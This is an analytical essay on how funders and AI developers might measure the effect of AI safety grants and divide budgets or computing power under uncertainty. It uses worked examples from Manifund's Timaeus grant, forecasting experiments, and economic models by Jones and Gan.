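To compare different kinds of grant, a funder has to convert between their units. For example, the Center for AI Safety estimated that a student group produced 140 research years per million dollars. A grant that produced 200 viewer minutes per dollar would yield 200 million minutes for the same money. The two grants are equally good only if one research year is worth about 24,000 hours of viewing, which nobody has measured.

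### Timaeus and selection on success

Funders often point to a grant that turned out well. In August 2023, four experts with Manifund budgets gave about $143,000 to a planned six-month project on how structure forms inside neural networks during training. The project became Timaeus, a research organization that later raised several million dollars. In June 2026, Timaeus announced it was merging into Resolution, a new non-profit for AI alignment research, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving.

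Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats the early donors like investors in a start-up. It credits Timaeus with 20 percent of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, and divides this by the roughly $600,000 that Timaeus raised in 2023. At the resulting 53-fold return, the first $143,000 would be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had spent on all such grants.

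The result depends heavily on the 20 percent figure, which Manifund calls conservative because about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus. At 5 percent, the stake would be worth $1.9 million, and at 50 percent, $19 million. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* also says that $52 million of the $160 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. Counting only the guaranteed $108 million reduces the stake to about $5.2 million, so the grant would only break even with the whole programme.

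A bigger problem is that the return is measured in later funding. When later investors pay more for shares in a start-up, the early investors can sell theirs at a profit, whereas a large grant to a non-profit is a cost that someone hopes will do good. If Resolution spent all its money and discovered nothing useful, the return would still be 53-fold. At best, the $160 million shows that one well-informed funder expects the research to be valuable.

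Manifund uses later grants as a price because no market exists to set one. It has long wanted "impact markets", in which early donors could sell the credit for good results to later ones. In *What happened to impact markets*, Manifund concedes that its plan to prove the idea with small-scale tests didn't work out.

The calculation also credits the first donors with everything that followed. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, an earlier review of Manifund's grants, Richardson thought that Timaeus would probably have got its later money anyway, though this was not guaranteed, and that the clearest benefit was that the work started several months sooner. Jesse Hoogland, who led the project, agreed that it had started months sooner, and was also "pretty sure" that the early public support had played a significant role in winning later grants.

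Starting a project sooner is usually worth much less than the whole project. If research leads to a safeguard that lowers annual risk by 0.03 points, bringing it forward by four months removes 0.01 points once. The donor can't also claim the 0.03 points in every later year. Manifund argues that months could matter a great deal, since one forecast puts the leading AI company only three months ahead when it fully automates its research. If the safeguard would otherwise arrive too late for a critical period, four months could account for most of its value.

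Finally, people are discussing this grant because it succeeded. When raising money for 2026, Manifund argued that looking at a few successes "can prove the value of our program", and used an AI model to help pick the best grants afterwards. Suppose every grant has a 1 percent chance of a spectacular result, however carefully the funder chooses. A programme that makes 50 grants then has a 39 percent chance of at least one such result. If ten such programmes exist, about four will have a success to advertise, although none has any special skill.

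Manifund has a partial answer, because it compared the gain from Timaeus with the cost of all its grants, including the failures. That is the right comparison if one success is supposed to justify the cost of all the grants. But a single success is weak evidence about the next 50 grants. A fairer test would compare what happened to everyone who applied in 2023, including those who got nothing. Outsiders can do part of this, because Manifund publishes a list of all its grants and Richardson's review discusses three that fitted the programme less well.

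### The dispute over an AI safety GiveWell

GiveWell, a charity evaluator, publishes estimates of how much good a donation to global health will do. In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (September 2025), Trazzi asked whether anyone published similar estimates for AI safety, such as how much giving $10 million to one organization would reduce the risk of human extinction by 2035.

Michael Dickens replied that no one could do this with anything close to GiveWell's rigour. An evaluator would have to make up numbers for highly uncertain inputs, readers would disagree about them, and changing them would radically change the results. Dickens still thought people should produce more of these estimates, because doing so forces them to quantify their beliefs.

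Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy after working at GiveWell, pointed out that estimates go out of date quickly in this field. An election can drastically change the value of a group that works with one political party. GiveWell relies on studies that can take eight years, longer than most of the AI safety field has existed. Zabel also thought that few small and medium-sized donors would use the estimates, and that comparisons with global health depend on hard philosophical questions, such as how much future people count.

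Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, expected any such effort to fail unless it acknowledged these disagreements. Nanda suggested estimating what an extra million dollars would achieve under each of several stated worldviews. A project against engineered pandemics could easily rank above one against loss of control under one worldview and below it under another.

Austin Chen of Manifund gave two reasons: evaluators would have to criticize colleagues in a small, close-knit field where opinions travel by word of mouth, and large funders gain little by publishing their analyses, because they will get money either way and publishing exposes them to criticism. In April 2026 Chen reported that Manifund had published its analysis of video channels but had no other such work planned.

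A Longview employee told Trazzi that the organization uses cost-effectiveness estimates when advising people who give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety. Outsiders can't check these private estimates or learn from their mistakes.

Some applicants suspect that funders have little to publish. One US advocacy group closed in 2025 after the main funders had turned it down. Its director accused them of judging most grants by intuition, without scoring them against written criteria. One funder's rejection letter said the group's counterfactual impact did not clear an "especially high bar", but gave no estimate of that impact and no definition of the bar.

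Fund managers defended relying on judgement. One doubted that any well-functioning fund had formal criteria. Another had once suggested counting the "micro-dooms", or millionths of a catastrophe, averted per dollar, but now thought correct estimates were so difficult that funders mostly had to make qualitative guesses. A third worried that applicants would chase targets, for example by arranging hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff.

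Some funders have published what they consider when assessing grants. Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking* lists the questions its staff ask about every grant, including what would happen without it. The staff make quantitative predictions about a grant's effects and later ask whether they would make the same grant again. Open Philanthropy also published a list of considerations for grants in AI policy. But neither funder published how much weight it gives each question or what score an applicant needs, so a rejected applicant can't tell which answer was decisive.

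Scores would make a funder's decisions more consistent, but they could still measure the wrong thing. Points for meetings or papers reward outputs, which are only the first link in the chain. It would be more useful to estimate each link separately, along with the chance that someone else would have paid. The funder could later check some of those estimates and see which it tends to get wrong. The grant in the worked example would score four micro-dooms before counting the freed money, and a reader who disagreed could see which estimates produced that score.

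### Designs that could measure a grant's effect

A funder can learn more about what its grants changed by leaving some decisions to chance. In most rounds, a few applications are clearly good, many are clearly weak, and reviewers can't reliably rank those in between. The funder could fund the best, reject the weakest, and hold a lottery among the rest. Some scientific funders, including the Swiss National Science Foundation, draw lots to break ties. The funder loses little this way because, as far as anyone can tell, the applications that lose the lottery are no better than those that win.

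Suppose the outcome is whether an outside group adopts the applicant's work within three years. If 20 percent of losers and 50 percent of winners achieve this, a lottery with 36 winners and 36 losers would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If winning raised the rate only to 30 percent, the lottery would need about 290 of each. A funder of small grants might reach 36 of each in a few rounds, but reaching 290 would probably require several funders to pool their results.

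A lottery accounts for part of the displacement, because some losers will find money elsewhere, which narrows the gap between winners and losers, as it should. But the comparison leaves out what the other funders would have done with that money if they hadn't given it to the losers. Interference can also make the grant look less effective than it is, if losers use a tool that a winner publishes, or more effective, if a winner merely beats a loser to a result.

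Funders that already score applications can compare applicants just above and just below the cut-off. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants, has used scores from −5 to +5 and a threshold that has ranged from 2.0 to 2.9. Applicants who scored 2.8 and 3.0 are probably similar, so a large gap in what they later achieved would suggest that the money mattered. Changes in the threshold allow a second comparison, because an application that scored 2.7 would have been funded at a threshold of 2.0 but not at 2.9. However, the field may also have changed between those rounds.

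This design needs more applicants than a lottery to be equally precise, and it fails if reviewers move their favourites above the cutoff. Both designs also measure the effects of borderline grants only. Those estimates help a funder decide whether to expand a programme, because the next dollar would go to applicants near the cutoff, but they show little about the effect of a $160 million grant.

Funders can record predictions for grants of any size. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) describes how Open Philanthropy's staff attach probabilities to outcomes, such as a 70 percent chance that a grantee reaches a milestone within a year. Open Philanthropy reports that by March 2022 its staff had made 2,850 predictions and scored 743 of the 1,345 that were ready to score.

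The average squared error was 0.217, compared with 0.25 for always predicting 50 percent. The predictions were well calibrated overall, although staff were overconfident when they gave probabilities of 90 percent or more. These results could overstate accuracy, because staff usually scored their own predictions. Staff also planned to score many of the overdue predictions when the grant came up for renewal, so scores may be missing for grants that never reached that point. GiveWell had results for 198 of the 660 grant forecasts it made between 2021 and 2023.

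Accurate predictions show that a funder understands its grantees, but they don't show that its money changes anything, because a funder could correctly predict every milestone of a project that would have gone ahead anyway. To estimate the grant's effect, the funder needs one forecast with the grant and another without it.

*Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, an August 2026 post by an employee of the forecasting company FutureSearch, did this for 18 AI safety proposals. The company's AI system estimated the chance that outsiders would adopt each project's work by the end of 2028 if the donor gave nothing, part of the money or all of it. If the donor gave nothing, other donors could still fund the project. The table shows three of the results.

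| Organization | Outcome | Full request | Chance with no donation | Chance with full donation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 250 parliamentarians outside the US publicly support its campaign | $1 million | 39% | 70% | 31 points |
| Transluce | Two leading AI companies or government institutes report using its tools | $1.96 million | 21% | 31% | 10 points |
| Timaeus | Two independent groups use or extend its methods | $589,000 | 46% | 49% | 3 points |

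Timaeus has almost the smallest difference of the 18, even though Manifund considers it perhaps the best AI safety grant of 2023. FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts* explains that Timaeus's researchers now have so much institutional funding that another donation would change little. An excellent early grant therefore doesn't imply that another grant to the same organization would be a good investment.

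The differences can't be used to rank the grants by how much risk each would remove, because signatures from parliamentarians and new uses of a research method are different outcomes, and neither has a known effect on risk. Each forecast also covers only one project's own work, so it doesn't subtract what other researchers would achieve if that project failed.

The estimates also vary with the forecaster. FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* reports that another AI system, Claude Code, put ControlAI's chance without a donation at 55 percent instead of 39, and the GPAI Policy Lab's at 28 percent instead of 11. These gaps of 16 and 17 points are about as large as many of the effects the forecasts are meant to estimate.

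Nobody can fully check a pair of forecasts of what will happen with and without a grant, because the funder either gives the money or doesn't. But a funder that awarded grants by lottery could test its forecasts across many applicants. It would record both forecasts for every applicant before the draw, then score the "with" forecasts on the winners and the "without" forecasts on the losers. Over enough rounds, it would learn whether its estimates of the difference are too high or too low, and could correct them for larger grants that it would never award by lottery. FutureSearch spent $57 on all 54 of its scenarios, so the forecasts need not cost much.

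## Dividing a budget when the estimates are uncertain

A company or funder that has an estimate for each option still has to decide how much to spend on each. Because returns usually diminish, it should divide the money so that the last dollar spent on each option it funds removes the same amount of risk. If the last dollar removed more risk in one option than in another, moving a dollar to the first would lower the total risk without increasing spending. An option should get nothing if even its first dollar would remove less risk than the last dollar spent elsewhere.

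Suppose a company has $10 million to spend on two pathways to catastrophe, with annual risks of 2 percent and 1 percent. Spending x million dollars on a pathway lowers its risk to

2% × e^(−0.1x) for the larger risk

1% × e^(−0.3x) for the smaller risk

At first, money removes 0.2 percentage points per million dollars from the larger risk (2 × 0.1) and 0.3 points from the smaller one (1 × 0.3). The company should therefore start with the smaller risk. After $1.35 million, the return there has fallen to 0.2 points per million, and the company should begin spending on both. The returns on the last dollar are equal when

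0.2 × e^(−0.1x) = 0.3 × e^(−0.3(10 − x))

where x is now the amount spent on the larger risk. The solution is about $6.5 million for the larger risk and $3.5 million for the smaller one. The total risk falls from 3 to 1.39 percent. Spending everything on the larger risk would leave 1.74 percent, and spending everything on the smaller one would leave 2.05 percent.

This calculation assumes that reducing risk by a point is equally valuable on either pathway, which may not hold for very large catastrophes. In an example from the American Economic Association's summary of Martin and Pindyck (2015), a society that eliminates the threat of catastrophic climate change should then be willing to pay somewhat less for a defence against asteroids, even though the asteroid risk is unchanged.

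### When an effectiveness estimate is wrong

The company probably has only a rough estimate of the 0.3 in the second formula. If the true figure is 0.1, it should spend about $1.5 million on the smaller risk instead of $3.5 million, and if it is 0.9, about $2.5 million. Greater effectiveness can be a reason to spend less because the company soon removes most of the smaller risk and can do more good elsewhere.

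The table shows the total risk left by four ways of dividing the budget. The last column gives each split's regret in the worst of the three cases, which is how much more risk it leaves than the best split would have left.

| Larger risk / smaller risk ($ million) | Risk left if the figure is 0.1 | If 0.3 | If 0.9 | Largest regret (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 / 1.5 | 1.716% | 1.492% | 1.114% | 0.098 |
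| 7.5 / 2.5 | 1.724% | 1.417% | 1.050% | 0.023 |
| 7.25 / 2.75 | 1.728% | 1.407% | 1.053% | 0.013 |
| 6.5 / 3.5 | 1.749% | 1.394% | 1.087% | 0.037 |

If the company keeps its original split, it doesn't know whether the remaining risk will be 1.1 or 1.7 percent, but knowing the true figure would have let it remove at most another 0.037 percentage points. It could instead use minimax regret, which chooses the split that falls least short of the best one in the worst case. That split, $7.25 million and $2.75 million, is within 0.013 percentage points of the best in all three cases, though it is not the best in any of them.

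An error that affects both pathways equally matters even less. If both risks were a tenth as large, the best split would be the same.

### How much to spend in total

The absolute size of the risks matters when deciding how large the budget should be. Jones (2025), an economist at Stanford, tries to estimate the right amount for society as a whole in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* US agencies value preventing a death at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US gross domestic product (GDP) per person. Jones also notes that Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

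In Jones's model, people choose what share s of their income to spend on reducing a one-time risk of extinction. At the best share,

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, and $10 million is about 180 years' worth. If effectiveness is 0.01 and the risk is 1 percent, multiplying the three gives 1.8 percent, so people should spend a little under 1.8 percent of their income.

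In the full model's baseline, a 1 percent risk arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones calculates that the optimal spending is then 15.8 percent of GDP every year, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent. This calculation places no value on future generations. Including one future generation as large as the present one raises optimal spending to 29.5 percent of GDP.

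Optimal spending falls to 7.2 percent of GDP if spending a year's GDP would remove only 20 percent of the removable risk, and to 12.5 percent if it would remove 80 percent. It falls in the second case for the same reason that the company should spend less on a pathway where money works very well. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with varied inputs. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, puts 1 percent of GDP at more than $310 billion a year. In a third of the simulations, it was best to spend nothing, mostly because the risk was small and money did little to reduce it.

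These answers appear too high even on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP and removes 0.33 percentage points of risk. In the model, a life is worth roughly 120 years of consumption by the time the risk arrives, so the benefit is worth only about 0.4 years of consumption. The March 2025 version of the paper seems to count ten years of spending when calculating the risk removed, but only one year of lost consumption when calculating the cost.

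If we counted the full cost, the best baseline spending would be zero, because even the first dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth of protection. Spending would become worthwhile if money were about two and a half times as effective, or if people valued that one future generation. Jones told Gilson that the right amount is far more than society spends now. This could still be true, because the first few billion dollars may buy much more protection per dollar than in the model, but settling the question requires better evidence on effectiveness.

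### How productive safety research would have to be

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan asks how effective safety research must be for a regulator to meet two limits, rather than assuming an effectiveness and calculating a budget. The first limit is a ceiling on the monthly hazard from AI development. The second is that no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, because a longer delay could let a rival country take the lead.

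In Gan's model, safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, that multiplies the hazard of every later model by e^(−S). Adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard. The minimum productivity follows in four steps:

1. Without any safety knowledge, the most capable model in the scenario would have a hazard about 57 times the ceiling. Bringing it down to the ceiling takes about 5.8 halvings.
2. If a developer used all its computing power for safety research, and the research was as productive as Gan's fitted value, each halving would take 2.9 months. The developer would need at least 17.2 months (calculated from unrounded figures).
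3. Development takes 18 months at full speed and may run 12 months late, so the developer has 30 months.
4. The research must therefore be at least 17.2 ÷ 30, or 0.57, times as productive as the fitted value. Below that, no plan can keep both promises.

A productivity of 0.57 might still be too low, because the calculation leaves no computing power for developing the models. Gan describes a plan that works at 0.69. The developer spends a year on safety research alone, then develops its models at the original pace. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can go to safety research. Gan's results don't show whether any plan would work between 0.57 and 0.69.

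At a productivity of 0.69, this plan would lower the chance of catastrophe from the scenario's 75 percent to 8 percent, but customers would lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below the fitted value, another plan of the same kind would cost customers only 4.1 percent. The plan also depends on early research remaining useful. If that research lost half its value as models became more capable, even the fitted productivity would not be enough.

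The fitted value is a guess because, in Gan's words, "Nobody has measured" this productivity. It rests on the assumed fall from 75 to 40 percent after a 12-month pause. Both percentages come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), which gives them "for the sake of example" and says its authors are highly uncertain. In that paper, the 40 percent figure applies to a policy under which outside assessors would estimate each company's risk and the government would cap it, not to a pause. Gan also assumes that the two are equivalent.

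### Dividing computing power

Another of Gan's papers, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses the same calibration and applies the equal-return rule to computing power, which a developer divides among capability research, safety research and serving customers. At the best division, an extra unit of computing power is equally valuable in all three uses.

In the model's baseline, 5 percent of computing power goes to safety research, and the risk is 75 percent. The regulator will let customers lose up to 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would otherwise receive during the 18 months of full-speed development. If safety research gets a constant share of computing power, that limit allows the share to rise to 14.8 percent, which lowers the risk to 57.7 percent. Giving safety research more than a third of computing power at first and then tapering off lowers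 the risk to about 51 percent for the same loss of services. This schedule works better because knowledge gained early protects against more of the later hazard, and because customers lose less while computing power is still scarce and the models are weaker. For comparison, Anthropic estimated that safety work received about 6 percent of its research computing power during one week of 2026.

The extra computing power can come from customers or from capability research. The better source depends on how much of capability research's computing power customers can use once development is finished. If they can use all of it, delaying the end of development deprives them of a lot of services. Taking computing power from customers then removes 0.084 units of cumulative hazard per unit of lost services, while taking it from capability research removes 0.062. If customers can't use any of it, the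 figure for capability research rises to 0.111, making it the better source.

The paper also tests how well a developer can divide its budget without knowing how safety research works. It considers 13 possibilities, which differ in how productive the research is, how well its results carry over to stronger models, and whether it also speeds up capability research. The developer must commit to fixed shares in advance and picks those with the smallest worst-case regret. In the ten cases where safety research doesn't speed up capability research, these shares leave at most 0.15 points more risk than the best fixed shares the paper tested.

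If customers can use all the freed computing power, the worst regret across the 13 cases is 5.9 points. Finding out whether safety research speeds up capability research would eliminate this regret, but finding out whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it. Measuring productivity is therefore valuable to a regulator that promises a particular level of risk, but it may do little for a developer that only has to divide its computing power. A choice with little regret can still be very dangerous. In one of the 13 cases, where the danger continues after development ends, the chosen shares leave a 99 percent chance of catastrophe.

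### Spreading money across worldviews

People sometimes disagree about which risk is largest, as well as about how much spending reduces each risk. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth* lists forecasts of the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters put it at 0.38 percent and experts in the field at 3 percent. If this eightfold gap applies equally to every pathway from AI to extinction, it greatly affects how a funder should divide money between AI and nuclear war, but not how to divide it among AI safeguards.

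Suppose a funder considers two worldviews equally likely. Under one, the risk from misuse is 2 percent and the risk from loss of control is 0.2 percent. Under the other, the two figures are reversed. The funder has $10 million, and spending x million dollars on either risk multiplies that risk by e^(−0.3x). If the funder fully trusts the first worldview, it spends about $8.8 million on misuse. This leaves a total risk of 0.28 percent if that worldview is right and 1.43 percent if it is wrong, or 0.85 percent on average. An even split leaves 0.49 percent under either worldview.

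Spreading the money helps here because returns diminish. A donor whose gift is too small to affect the returns would remove more risk on average by giving everything to the best option, even if it is only slightly better than the next.

Some policies are attractive under several worldviews. The AI Futures Project suggests barring companies from using a model for AI research until nine months after it was trained. If AI can rapidly improve itself, the rule would slow development a lot when speed is most dangerous. If it can't, the rule would change little, so people who doubt the danger would give up little by accepting it.

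### What another test is worth

Before paying for a test, the company can calculate how much a perfectly accurate result would be worth to it. *Value of GCR Information* (Barrett, 2017) gives a method for doing this for research on global catastrophic risks, using asteroid impacts as an example. Barrett measures the value of information by how much it improves the cost-effectiveness of reducing risk, so the method doesn't require putting a price on lives.

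Suppose the company with $10 million thinks the effectiveness figure for the smaller risk is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.3 or 0.9. Without a test, its best split is $7.3 million on the larger risk and $2.7 million on the smaller one, which leaves an average risk of 1.396 percent. If a perfect test revealed the true figure, the company could choose the best split for that figure, and the average risk would fall by about 0.009 percentage points to 1.387 percent. The last million dollars of the budget removes about 0.095 percentage points, so the company should pay no more than about $98,000 for the test. This is only about 1 percent of its budget, even though the highest possible figure is nine times the lowest.

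A real test would be worth less than a perfect one because its result could be wrong. SaferAI's expert exercise on one ransomware scenario cost $10,000. A similar exercise would pay for itself here if it provided just over a tenth of the perfect test's value.

The test is worth more when its result could move the whole budget from one risk to the other. With only $1 million, the company should put all of it towards the larger risk if the figure is 0.1, and all of it towards the smaller risk if the figure is 0.3 or 0.9. In that case, a perfect test would be worth about $120,000, or 12 percent of the budget. Sharing the result also makes a test more valuable. If 100 companies each had $10 million and faced the same choice, the answer would be worth up to $9.8 million to them combined.

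A test is worth nothing if no result could change the decision. Suppose the company has to spend the whole $10 million on one pathway. Spending it on the larger risk removes 1.26 points, while spending it on the smaller risk can remove at most 1 point, however effective the money is. The company should therefore choose the larger risk without testing.

The harm from waiting for a test result can also exceed the price of the test. Suppose the risks are spread evenly over a year and safeguards start working as soon as the company pays for them. If the company holds back all $10 million until the test is finished, then after about two days the delay has done more harm than even a perfect result could prevent. But whatever the test shows, the company should spend at least $6.5 million on the larger risk and $1.5 million on the smaller one. If it spends that much immediately and holds back only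 the remaining $2 million, it can wait about two weeks before that happens.
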